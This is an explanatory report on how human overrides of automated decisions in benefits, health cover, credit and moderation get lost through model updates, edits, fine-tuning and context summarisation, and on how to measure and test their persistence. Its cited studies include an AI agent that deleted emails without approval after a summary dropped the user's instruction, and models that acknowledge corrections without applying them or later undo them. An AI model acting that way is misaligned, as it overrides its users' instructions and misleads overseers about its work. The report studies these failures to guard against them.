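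If real differences have variance *D* and each ruling adds noise with variance *V*, averaging *n* rulings reduces the noise variance to *V*/*n*. The best weight for that average is *D*/(*D* + *V*/*n*), which is the formula *n*/(*n* + *k*) with *k* = *V*/*D*.

With *k* = 4, one override moves the estimate 20% of the way and four move it 50%. A ruling that the person qualifies counts as 0 on the agency's scale.

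| Successful appeals | Weight | A score of 0.82 becomes | A score of 0.95 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Irene would narrowly keep her benefit after one appeal, while someone who started at 0.95 would have to win twice. Neither score would be close to 0.10, which is what one successful appeal justifies if officers are right nine times out of ten. If Irene won one appeal a year, her score would not fall to 0.10 until she was in her eighties.

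The system could remove even this protection by mistakenly counting the original refusal as a ruling with a value of 1. Her two rulings would then average 0.5, her score would fall only to 0.71, and the agency would refuse her.

The weight is low partly because the same *k* applies to every ruling, even one based on an employer's written admission. With *k* = 0.25 for rulings based on new documents, one override would move the estimate 80% of the way, to 0.16. But an adjustment that large would also hide a real job if Irene had one, because it records that she differs from similar claimants but not why.

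### A store outside the model

Overrides kept in a separate store survive a model update because they are not part of the model. At Irene's review, the software looks up her overrides and removes the warehouse wages before it uses version 5.0 to calculate a score.

For a ruling about her walking, it would instead let the model score her, but would hold any refusal that conflicts with the ruling until an officer has looked at the case.

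A store can fail if it can't match the returning case, if nobody updates an old entry, or if a new model gets the excluded information from another input. Suppose the stored rule removes the employer's monthly wage entries, and version 5.0 adds Irene's total income for the year from the tax authority. That total includes the same warehouse wages, so the rule runs as written but her score is still 0.82. Whenever developers add an input, they need to check whether it contains information that an override excludes.

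The agency also has to make every process that can lead to a refusal check the store of overrides first. If a fraud team runs its own copy of the model and can stop payments without checking the store, Irene's override protects her only from refusals by the benefits team.

### Editing the model directly

Direct editing is mainly a technique for language models, so suppose the agency uses one to read claimants' files and draft decisions. Such a model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training. The developers could use an editing method to change the model's answer to "Does Irene Kowal have a job?" from yes to no. The method finds parameters that seem to affect that answer and changes them slightly.

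The edit records an answer but no reason, evidence or review date. If Irene takes a job, somebody has to remember the edit and reverse it.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares editing methods with SCR, a system that stores new facts as text and retrieves the relevant ones when the model answers. The table shows some of the results for an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model.

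| Method | New facts right, one edit at a time | New facts right, after a sequence of edits | Score on unrelated questions after the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 3% | 15.5% |
| ROME (edits parameters) | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit (edits parameters) | 43% | 46% | 8% |
| SCR (separate text store) | 85% | 90% | 15.5% |

An agency grants overrides all year, so it would make edits in sequence. Most of the editing methods collapsed under sequential edits. SCR took longer to answer because it has to search its store and the model has to read more text. That delay hardly matters in a yearly benefit review, but it could matter to a platform that checks every upload.

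Ren and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from changing a model's internal signals in directions where they normally hardly vary. A change of 0.01 is trivial where signals normally vary by 10, but it is ten times the usual variation where they vary by 0.001. After such a disproportionate change, later layers of the model receive signals unlike any they handled in training, which may be why unrelated answers go wrong. For several methods, larger distortions went with worse results, though the link was not statistically significant for AlphaEdit. The paper presents this explanation as a testable hypothesis.

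Editing the model's information about one person can also affect what it writes about others. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), edits changed the answers to unrelated questions more when those questions shared wording with the edited one. An edit about Irene Kowal could plausibly change what the model writes about an Irene Kowalski, or about other people whose files name the same employer.

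Ordinary accuracy tests may miss the damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) describes a model that scored the same on a standard multiple-choice test after 1,000 edits but had become much worse at telling when to rely on a document. Its error on that measure rose twentyfold compared with a model given random changes of a similar size. In a benefits agency, such a model might give too little weight to an employer's letter submitted by another claimant.

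### Edits that vanish after further training

Developers often adapt a finished model by training it further on a new task, which is called fine-tuning. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested whether edits survive fine-tuning across 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training methods. Edits usually became less reliable, even though the new training was unrelated to the edited facts. In the worst case the paper highlights, the success rate of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50%.

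The model did not always go back to its original answer. In one example, an edit had changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". A lost override could also lead to a new mistake, and staff watching only for the old one might miss it.

Edits involving common words such as "English" or "piano" survived more often than those involving rarer words. If that pattern holds more widely, edits to facts about individual claimants would be at particular risk of disappearing, because most surnames and all claim numbers are rare.

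One possible remedy is to keep the edited layers unchanged during later training. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that this preserved more edits in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. When they trained all the layers, the model lost more of its edited facts than of the facts it had learned in its original training.

Cheng and colleagues found the opposite effect with Llama 2. After 100 edits, the success rate was 96%. It rose to 98% after they trained every layer, but fell to 72% after they trained only the unedited layers. They think that a model spreads each fact over many layers, and that training fewer layers changes each one more. The two studies used different models and editing methods, so an agency can't assume that freezing the edited layers will keep its overrides.

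Both studies edited facts such as a person's native language, not rulings about real claimants, and used small, fairly old models. Still, an agency that relied on edits would have to check all of them after each round of training and redo any that were lost. It would need a list of its overrides outside the model, and creating that list is most of the work of building an override store.

### Cases that only the old model got right

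An update can also harm people who never needed an override. In an experiment reported in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019), participants could accept an AI adviser's recommendation, which was right 80% of the time at first, or work out the answer themselves at a cost. With practice, they could learn where the adviser tended to go wrong. The human-AI teams did worse after an update that made the adviser more accurate overall but added errors in new places. Updates that added no such errors improved the teams' results.

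Irene's agency could have the same problem. Its officers may know by now that version 4.1 mishandles wages filed under a mistyped number, but they won't yet know where to look for version 5.0's mistakes.

In image recognition, *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) called these new errors "negative flips", meaning that the old model classified an image correctly and the new one does not. Its training method reduces them by giving extra weight to examples that the old model got right. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) adapted this kind of training to individual users and improved the trade-off between accuracy and consistency by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users.

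Yan and colleagues' method would not help Irene as it stands, because it protects only cases the old model got right, and version 4.1 wrongly scored her at 0.82. To include her, developers would have to compare version 5.0 with the agency's final decisions after appeals instead of the old model's scores. Even then, the extra weight might not keep her score below 0.70.

### Recent measurements of lost answers

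An update can change many individual decisions while leaving average accuracy almost the same. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that was trained on medical exam questions and then tested on four other tasks. On average, 3.56% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. If an update had the same effect on 100,000 benefit decisions, 3,560 people would newly receive a wrong decision, while the agency's overall accuracy would barely change.

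In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied something closer to what an agency might do, which is to keep its written instructions and replace the model. They asked successive versions of several language models to grade how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with human ones.

With one set of instructions, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash produced negative flips in 2.3% of cases. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite produced them in 5.7%, even though overall accuracy improved. The figure was 28.0% for the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini.

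The paper describes these figures as shares of the older model's correct grades, but they match the paper's accuracy results only if they are shares of all grades. Accuracy fell by 21 percentage points, from about 58% with GPT-4o Mini to about 37% with GPT-5 Mini. Losing 28% of the correct grades would lower accuracy by only about 16 points. If the 28% is instead a share of all grades, GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of the grades wrong that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

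More detailed instructions did not reliably reduce flips. When the models had to work through a list of questions about each passage, flips fell from 28.0% to 11.5% between the two GPT models but rose from 4.8% to 11.5% between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash. Repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost identical accuracy, so chance variation probably explains little of the rise.

It would help if developers could predict which cases an update will get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model or a large difference between the two versions' outputs. The best sign varied with the task and the update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This fixed some cases the update had broken, but it also discarded correct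 answers from the new model and seldom gave a clear net gain.

Going back to the old model wouldn't help Irene, because it refused her too. Her agency already has a list of its overrides and can run those cases through the new version before releasing it, so it doesn't need to predict which overrides are at risk.

### The lack of evidence from live decisions

These measurements come from experiments and benchmarks. Research closer to decisions about people mostly describes the risk or simulates it. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) notes that a lender may refuse someone it would previously have approved, even if its updated model is more accurate on average. Bansal and colleagues simulated updates in three high-stakes fields.

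*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) proposes judging a new risk model partly by whether it keeps the old model's correct rankings of patients. This suits a hospital deciding whom to see first, but it is less useful for a benefit with a fixed threshold, because version 5.0 could keep every claimant in the same order and still raise Irene's score from 0.66 to 0.72.

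Nobody seems to have published a count of the human overrides that a benefits agency, insurer or lender lost when it changed models. The closest documented case is TennCare's 2019 conversion, which replaced a computer system rather than a trained model. The benchmark figures show that an update can undo correct results on a large scale, but they can't be used to estimate how many claimants have lost an override this way.

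### Corrections that exist only in the working text

Correcting a language model in conversation usually doesn't change the model's parameters. The correction only becomes part of the model's context, the text it is working from. If a caseworker tells an assistant, "The warehouse wages belong to someone else, so don't count them," the assistant can follow that instruction only while it remains in the context.

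A chatbot normally starts a new conversation without the corrections made in an earlier one. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), researchers corrected several chatbots that had given harmful answers, and every chatbot accepted the correction within the same conversation. The researchers then gave four of the chatbots the original prompts in new conversations, on the same day and a week later. These four gave harmful answers about as often as before.

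Models can also stop following an instruction within one long conversation. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) found that, across 50 scenarios, GPT-5.4 retained 94% of the constraints it was given, Claude Sonnet 4.6 retained 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro retained 62%.

A model can acknowledge a correction without applying it. In coding tasks in *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections but changed their work to match only 86.4%. In writing tasks, they revised their work more often than they acknowledged the correction. Keeping a summary or an explicit record of the conversation's current state did not fully remove the influence of the earlier version.

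### What summaries leave out

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the software typically has a model summarise the work so far, deletes the original text and continues from the summary.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in any session before the software summarised its context. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

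In a wider test of several summarising methods, only 17% of such instructions survived on average. Far more survived in shorter texts, with about 90% surviving in some tests at a tenth of the usual length. The researchers inserted most of the instructions into long existing conversations, some of which combined unrelated ones, and this may have made the task harder than normal use. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions that had occurred naturally in coding tasks.

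Results are better in some real conversations. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 coding sessions between real users and AI agents. The next summary kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what the agent should leave alone, which are the same kind of instruction as "Don't count the warehouse wages."

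Each further summary can lose more, because the model writes it from the previous one. In one of the team's benchmark tasks, which came with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Newer models may do better. The summary prompt already included an instruction to keep constraints, so repeating it is unlikely to be enough.

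The researchers suspect that models keep the information needed to finish the task. A model can finish Irene's review without information about her appeal, but it will reach the wrong result.

### Keeping corrections out of the summary

Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction into a separate list, and add that list to the context after every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the instructions, and the main model complied in 93% to 96% of tests.

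A model may not follow a correction even when it is in the context. In the email experiment, repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. Irene's agency should therefore apply her overrides through the separate store, as with the scoring model, rather than rely on a note in the context.

A list that grows for years will not fit into the context either, so the software has to choose which entries to retrieve. Many systems pick the notes whose wording is most similar to the current question. Suppose the assistant searches for notes on "income eligibility" and retrieves the five closest matches. Irene's note, "mistyped digit, warehouse employer", ranks sixth, so the model decides without it even though the agency still has the ruling. Retrieving all of a claimant's overrides by claimant number would avoid this, because few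 people will have more than a handful.

Retrieving too much can also let a memory about one topic affect an unrelated one. In a sample of 50 cases from *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models disregard stored memories when they should, this happened in 36% of cases with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 70% with Llama 4 Maverick. A note about disputed wages might lead the assistant to treat Irene as less trustworthy when it assesses her walking. The software should retrieve an override only when both the claimant and the question match.

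## Measuring override decay from appeal records

Irene's agency may store her override, find it at her next review and carry it through a model update, but her case alone can't show whether overrides usually last. The agency is most likely to have a figure for the share of appeals that claimants win, which doesn't measure whether the resulting overrides last.

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that people appealed in 2024, according to the health research group KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Two insurers that each reverse 800 of 1,000 appealed denials would both report a success rate of 80%, even if one reversed denials for 800 different people and never repeated those denials, while the other reversed denials for the same 200 people four times each.

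Losing overrides can raise the appeal success rate. If 1,000 claimants appeal and 500 win, the rate is 50%. If the agency then wrongly refuses 200 of the winners again, and all 200 appeal and 180 win, claimants have won 680 of 1,200 appeals, or 57%.

### The records an agency has to link

To measure persistence, the agency has to follow each person from the override through every later decision on the same question.

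| Data | Irene's entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Claimant 48213, with any earlier case numbers | Her second refusal looks like someone else's first |
| Question | Do the wages filed under her number count as her income? | A refusal over a missed appointment counts as a repeat |
| Override date | 6 May 2025 | Nobody can tell how long the override lasted |
| Later decisions | Refused again on 3 March 2026 | Nobody knows which overrides have faced another decision |
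| Reasons | The warehouse wages, both times | Justified and unjustified lapses look the same |
| Exits | None; she is still claiming | People who left count as if their overrides had held |

The later decisions must include approvals. Without them, the agency can't distinguish an override that has held through three reviews, which is considerable evidence of persistence, from one with no later decision, which is no evidence at all.

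Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tracks decisions on its disability benefit through reconsideration and appeal. In the five years to April 2026, 78% of planned reviews left the award unchanged or increased it, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). The review totals include people who won their award only at reconsideration or appeal. A separate figure for them would show how often their awards survive a review, but not which losses were justified.

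The department has also recorded why claimants win. Disability Rights UK's *7 in 10 PIP appeals won on the same evidence* reports that in 2021, tribunals reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts in 59% of successful appeals. Persuasive oral evidence accounted for 32%, and new written evidence for 1%. An override based on the same facts leaves no new document or corrected record, so the department could check whether these overrides lapse more often than others.

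### The recurrence rate

The *recurrence rate* is the share of overridden cases that receive the same adverse decision again within a stated period. If 100 people win overrides and the agency refuses 24 of them again on the same question within a year, the 12-month recurrence rate is 24%. The rate includes cases where the override lapsed for a justified reason.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a rare real-world example in 2015. In an earlier study, about 1,000 consumers had checked their credit reports for errors. A year after participants disputed errors, the FTC obtained new reports for 202 whose files the credit bureaus had changed. Two of them (1%) had a deleted item back on their file, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015).

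Rhode's *FTC Reviews Credit Report Dispute Process and Reaches Conclusion* reprints a summary of the study with slightly different totals. It counts two of 207 people (about 1%), but two of 400 disputes (0.5%), because many people had more than one dispute. An agency therefore has to choose whether to count people or overrides before it compares its rate with anyone else's.

With only two cases, the true rate per person could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.5%. Comparing reports a year apart also misses any item that returned and disappeared again between the two reports. Even a low rate can affect many people. If half of Equifax's roughly 765,000 monthly disputes led to a change and 0.5% of those changes were reversed within a year, each month's disputes would produce about 1,900 reinsertions.

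The rate also depends on how often the system makes decisions. For British claimants whose new awards run for three years before a review, a 12-month recurrence rate would be close to zero even if every assessor ignored earlier rulings. So the agency should also report how many overrides lapse at the first review, at the second, and so on.

### The survival curve

Override decay is the fall over time in the share of overrides that have not yet lapsed without justification. A simple recurrence rate doesn't properly account for people who die, move away or stop claiming. A *survival curve* accounts for them when estimating that share at each point after an override.

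In a hypothetical example, 100 people win overrides on the same day. By month 6, the agency has wrongly repeated its refusal for 10 of them. Then 20 of the other 90 leave the benefit. By month 12, the agency has wrongly refused 14 of the remaining 70.

| Period | Overrides still in force at the start | Unjustified lapses | Survive this period | Survive since the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 6 | 100 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
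| Months 7 to 12 | 70 | 14 | 80% | 72% |

Survival at 12 months is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 72%. Subtracting all 24 lapses from 100 gives 76%, but that assumes the 20 leavers' overrides held in the second half of the year, when the system made no decisions about them. Excluding the leavers gives 24 lapses among 80 people, or 70% survival, but that ignores the six months when the leavers' overrides did hold.

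The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of overrides still in force over time. If *n* overrides are in force at the start of a period and *d* of them lapse during it, the share that survives the period is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these shares together gives the survival curve. With exact dates, the agency can recalculate at each lapse, so someone who leaves in month 9 counts until then.

The method assumes that the leavers would have lapsed at the same rate as everyone else. Four of the 20 would then have lapsed, making 28 lapses in all. The true figure would be 76% if none of them had lapsed and 56% if all of them had. The assumption is reasonable for people who moved abroad, but not for people who stopped claiming because they expected another refusal.

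The agency should record a justified lapse, such as a refusal after Irene finds a real job, as an exit on that date. If it wrongly refuses her again and she gives up, the lapse is unjustified, and the agency must not record it as an exit just because she has left.

A sample of 100 is also small. In this example, chance alone could put the true survival rate anywhere from about 62% to 82%.

The shape of the curve can suggest where overrides get lost. If many lapse at the first review and hardly any after that, the agency may never have stored some of them. Similar losses at every review suggest that each assessor is deciding afresh. The agency should also plot lapses by calendar date to spot damage from a model update, because an update can affect old and new overrides in the same week.

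### Deciding which lapses were unjustified

One way to judge whether each repeated refusal had a good reason is a blind file review. The reviewer sees the evidence from the time of the override and the evidence available at the later decision, but not the score, the later decision or the result of any appeal. The reviewer says whether anything relevant to the ruling had changed. The agency should include cases where it continued the benefit, so that reviewers can't assume every file ended in a refusal.

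This method depends on the file being complete and accurate. If Irene's walking improved but nobody recorded it, a justified refusal will look unjustified. If an assessor wrote "condition improved" without measuring anything, the reviewer may accept a change that never happened.

The agency can estimate how often reviewers make these mistakes by giving them cases where later documents settled the facts. For example, they might recognise 90% of unjustified lapses but also label 20% of justified ones as unjustified. If they then call 34% of all lapses unjustified, the real share is only 20%, because (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20.

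Asking the people affected can't replace this work. When FTC interviewers followed up with people who had disputed accounts as not theirs, the people recognised in 24% of those disputes that the account might have been theirs.

An easier method uses the result of the next appeal, counting a win as an unjustified lapse of the override and a loss as a justified one. But most appeals, including those Acentra reviews, decide only whether the person qualifies now. A win may therefore mean that the plan made a new mistake about new facts, rather than that it failed to apply the old ruling.

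Insurers may also concede an appeal because it is safer, even when the denial was correct. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that if an insurer upholds its own denial, an independent reviewer could overrule it, which would hurt the plan's official quality rating.

A patient whose condition has not changed could also lose an appeal because of poor record-keeping, which Acentra Health sees in some facilities. The method would then count an unjustified lapse as justified.

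An agency that counts only hearings will also miss the appeals it concedes beforehand. The DWP calls an appeal "lapsed" when it changes the decision in the claimant's favour before the tribunal hears the case, which is nearly the opposite of a lapsed override. Of the appeals against award reviews that followed assessments between 2021 and 2025, 45% lapsed, compared with 19% of appeals against initial decisions. Tribunals overturned only 1% of the review decisions at a hearing, but that excludes the appeals the department conceded.

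File review is the better method for the main estimate because it can cover people who never appealed. Appeal results are still useful for checking the reviewers' judgments.

### Choosing a comparison group

An agency that loses 28% of its overrides in a year may be failing to apply earlier rulings to later decisions, or it may make many mistakes about everyone. To tell which, it needs to compare the people who won overrides with other groups, as in this invented example.

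| Group | Wrongly refused within 12 months |
|---|---|
| People with overrides, under the usual process | 28% |
| Similar people whom the agency has never wrongly refused | 8% |
| People with overrides, whose cases go to an officer for a fresh decision | 20% |

People with overrides are 20 percentage points more likely to face a wrongful refusal than people whose first decision was correct. Part of that gap may exist because their cases are harder to judge. Someone who can walk 45 metres is more likely to need an appeal, and to be assessed wrongly at the next review, than someone who can't walk at all. Matching people by condition, income and time on the benefit reduces this problem but won't remove it.

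The third group helps separate errors caused by hard cases from those caused by a faulty process. Officers in this group see the current evidence but neither the model's score nor the earlier ruling. If they still wrongly refuse 20%, the usual process adds eight percentage points to the wrongful refusal rate of fresh human decisions. Hard cases or bad data could explain much of the 20%.

This comparison works only if the agency chooses at random which cases go to an officer. If it sends the doubtful ones, the officers will look worse than they are. The agency should also use the officers' decisions only for measurement and keep paying these claimants, because otherwise it would withdraw the protection of a ruling they had won.

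### The missing number in Acentra's figures

Acentra's review of repeat notices in nursing homes comes closer than most published data to measuring lost overrides. The 77% disagreement rate on repeat appeals suggests that many of the repeat notices were unjustified, since most of these patients still qualified for care.

Calculating a recurrence rate also requires the number of patients who had won an earlier appeal, which the published figures don't include. Suppose that ten patients account for all the repeats in every 100 notices, as the average of 2.7 suggests. The recurrence rate would be 50% if 20 patients had won a first appeal, but 25% if 40 had.

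The 77% figure can't fill that gap because it describes appeals rather than patients. The patient who received 12 notices may account for as many as 11 repeat appeals, but a recurrence rate for patients would count her only once. To calculate that rate, Acentra would also need discharge dates, because a patient who wins and goes home well three days later has had little time to receive another notice.

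The test for a wrong decision must also stay the same throughout. Lipschutz quotes Acentra's finding that 92% of patients still needed skilled nursing or therapy when the notice arrived, but *News to Note* reports that reviewers sided with the patient in 48% of Medicare Advantage cases. The two figures may cover different cases. A patient can also need skilled care without meeting Medicare's requirement of needing it every day in a nursing facility. Using 92% instead of 48% as the share of wrongful notices would almost double the number counted.

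### People who do not appeal

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment), and people appealed only 11.5% of those denials. The insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal, or 9% of the total. Because nobody appealed the 3.6 million others, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, even if every appeal reached the right result.

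The same gap can hide lost overrides. Suppose 1,000 people win overrides and an insurer refuses 200 of them again within a year. If 11.5% of the 200 appeal, the insurer receives 23 appeals, and at Acentra's 77% overturn rate, about 18 succeed. An insurer that counts only successful second appeals will report that 1.8% of overrides wrongly lapsed. If 77% of all 200 refusals were wrong, the true figure would be 15.4%.

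People who have won before may appeal more often than the general rate of 11.5%, because they know how the process works. If half of them appealed, the insurer would find 77 of the 154 unjustified lapses instead of 18. Counting appeals would still make overrides look more durable than they are.

Applying the appellants' success rate to everyone probably errs in the other direction, because people are more likely to appeal when their case is strong. In the health department's data for June 2024, patients appealed 36% of denials for long-term care hospitals and won 36% of those appeals. For inpatient rehabilitation they appealed 31% and won 43%, and for nursing facilities they appealed 18% and won 95%. The success rate was higher where a smaller share of denials was appealed, which is what we would expect if patients with the strongest cases are the most likely to appeal. But these kinds of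 care also differ in other ways, and some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal.

Differences in appeal rates can also distort comparisons between insurers. KFF found that members appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS. If both insurers wrongly denied the same number of people a second time, CVS could receive about 12 times as many second appeals.

Changes in how often people appeal also distort trends over time. People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, an increase that would raise repeat appeals by about half even if overrides lasted as long as before. Acentra Health reported early in 2025 that its appeals had risen by 198% since August 2019, while the Medicare population had grown by 10%.

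Some people stop appealing after they lose. The FTC interviewed 84 people who still believed their credit report was wrong after a bureau had rejected at least one of their disputes, and 42 of them planned to give up. The most common reason was that the error seemed unimportant or they had lost interest, but others lacked the time. Some may never have known the result, since 49 of all 121 people interviewed said the bureau had not told them that it had left the item unchanged. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that some of them may have forgotten the notice or thrown it away.

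These people had lost a first dispute, and there are no comparable figures for people who win and then face the same decision again. If half of them also gave up each time, an agency that started with 100 people's overrides and lost every override at each review would receive 50 appeals after the first review, 25 after the second and about 12 after the third. Its staff might think the problem was going away, when most of the people affected had stopped appealing.

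The remedy is to start from all repeated refusals, including those nobody appealed. In the example with 200 refusals, 177 people did not appeal. The insurer could pick 60 of their files at random for blind review. If reviewers found 30 of those refusals unjustified, about 88 of the 177 probably were. Adding the 18 successful appeals gives about 106 unjustified lapses among the original 1,000 overrides, or 10.6%. If people had left the plan during the year, the insurer would put these lapses into a survival curve instead of dividing by 1,000.

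### What existing records allow

Better health data may eventually become available. Medicare's administrators began a pilot this year to collect prior authorisation data by plan and type of service, and they expect to require it from all plans in 2027. KFF expects the data to take several years to become available. HHS OIG wants the administrators to collect data on each request, including its service type and contractor. To calculate a recurrence rate, they would also have to link each patient's requests and record which denials the patient had already overturned.

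Equifax may be able to do this sooner for credit files, using the three-year dispute records its consent order requires. If it also kept the date each deleted entry returned, it could draw a three-year survival curve.

Platforms' public reports rarely give more than totals, and the 210 successful appeals over the Colombian police cartoon became public only because the Oversight Board took the case.

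| Field | What published records allow | What is missing for override decay |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | How often British disability reviews cut or end awards, and how often tribunals reverse them | Separate results for people who had won before, with reasons |
| Health cover | The share of nursing-home appeals that follow a repeat notice, and how often reviewers disagree | The number of patients with earlier wins, and repeats that nobody appealed |
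| Content moderation | How many complaints platforms receive and how many decisions they reverse | A link from each new restriction to earlier reversals |
| Credit | A one-year recurrence rate of about 1% of people, from the FTC's small sample | A larger sample, the date each item returned, and whether its return was justified |

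## Testing whether a system keeps its overrides

Appeal records show which overrides an agency has already lost. Before Irene's agency switches to version 5.0 of its model, it also needs to know whether the new version would refuse her again. It can test the system on past and invented cases, then run a field trial to see whether the results hold for real claimants.

There seems to be no published standard for testing whether a system keeps its overrides, but the agency can borrow methods from software testing, undercover audits and hospital trials, and should start with the cheapest.

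| Test | Input | Expected result | What a failure means | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past overridden cases, unchanged | The system does not repeat the refusal | The system lost the ruling or gave it too little weight | Cases that return with different details |
| Paired | The same cases with one detail changed | The override holds if the detail is irrelevant, and the case reopens if it matters | The override's scope is too narrow or too wide | Mistakes by staff, contractors or data suppliers |
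| Whole-process | Invented cases sent through the real data feeds, contractors and notices | Payments continue and every notice is correct | At least one stage ignores the ruling | Rare faults, because the number of cases is small |
| Field trial | Real people with overrides, assigned at random to the old process or a new rule | Fewer unjustified lapses under the new rule | The rule does not work in practice, or the trial was too small | Effects that appear after the trial ends |

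### Replaying overridden cases

To replay Irene's case, the agency gives the new system her override record and the data behind her first refusal, including the warehouse wages. It sets the system's date to March 2026, when her next review is due, because a test dated May 2025 would not reveal a fault that makes overrides expire too early.

The agency should then run the following year's review too, because a correction can survive one step and disappear at the next. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restored AI agents to their exact state just after a mistake, so that every model faced the same problem. In one set of tasks, agents given repair instructions corrected the mistake in 57 runs but later undid the correction in 10 of them.

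Updates can undo correct results, so the agency should repeat the replay after every change to the model or the data. When both have changed, it helps to run the new model on the old data, then the old model on the new data, and then the new model on the new data. If Irene's case fails only in the third run, the two changes interact.

Old data may lack something the new model uses. Version 5.0, for example, takes an income total from the tax authority, and that total includes warehouse wages. Unless the tester adds that figure to Irene's old file, she will pass the replay but lose her benefit at the real review.

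She could also pass only because the scoring changed. Suppose version 5.0 gives wages less weight and scores her at 0.65. Her benefit would continue even if the software never found her override, and version 5.1 might refuse her again. The agency should run each case a second time with the override store switched off. If the system approves her both times, her case doesn't test the override.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) takes a similar precaution. It gives an AI agent outdated information and then a correction, in tasks designed so that an answer based on the outdated information fails. Checking only the final result can be misleading. In another set of tasks, Dokme and colleagues found that 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original mistake in place, including some with a duplicate payment.

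### How many cases to replay

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that 300 independent cases all pass is (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 5%. So if all 300 cases pass, the agency can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a shortcut, it can divide 3 by the number of cases, which gives an upper limit of about 3% for 100 cases and 0.1% for 3,000.

A 1% limit still allows considerable harm. If the agency has 20,000 overrides in force, up to about 200 people could lose theirs.

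If one of the 300 cases fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. After the developers fix the fault, the agency should test a fresh sample, because the fix may work only for the case that failed.

The calculation is also valid only if the cases are independent. If the 300 overrides come from only 30 causes, such as 30 employers who each mistyped several numbers, and all the cases with the same cause pass or fail together, the agency has only 30 independent results and the limit is about 10%. If the cases are independent but the system would have approved 180 of the 300 people without their overrides, only the other 120 cases test whether it keeps overrides, and the limit is 2.5%.

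The agency should draw the sample at random from the appeal office's decisions. If it draws from the override store, it will miss overrides that nobody stored.

A system that uses a language model may give different answers to the same case. If it refuses Irene in 20% of runs, one replay has a 20% chance of catching the problem, and ten replays have an 89% chance. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency in AI agents in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*. On a test of office tasks, their basic agent succeeded 64.4% of the time on average, but it completed only 51.6% of the tasks in all three runs. Ten replays of Irene's case still count as one case in the calculation above, because they don't test how the system treats other claimants.

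### Changing one detail at a time

A system that never reopens an override would pass every replay, but it would also keep paying Irene after she took a real job. Paired tests can catch this. In one version of each case, the tester changes a detail irrelevant to the ruling, and the override should hold without a new review. In the other, the tester changes the fact that the ruling rested on, and the system should send the case back to an officer rather than refuse it automatically.

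| Case | Irrelevant change: the override holds | Relevant change: the case reopens |
|---|---|---|
| Irene's benefit | The employer sends the same warehouse wages in a new file format | The employer writes that Irene did work in the warehouse after all |
| Lucía's cartoon | Her sister posts it as a different type of image file | Her sister adds a call to burn down a particular police station |
| The debt of Dana's husband | Another collector buys it and reports it under its own name and account number, without certifying it | The collector produces a card agreement with Dana's signature |

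A system passes a pair only if it gives the expected result for both versions. It will always fail the second version if it freezes every override, and it will fail the first if it sends every returning case to an officer.

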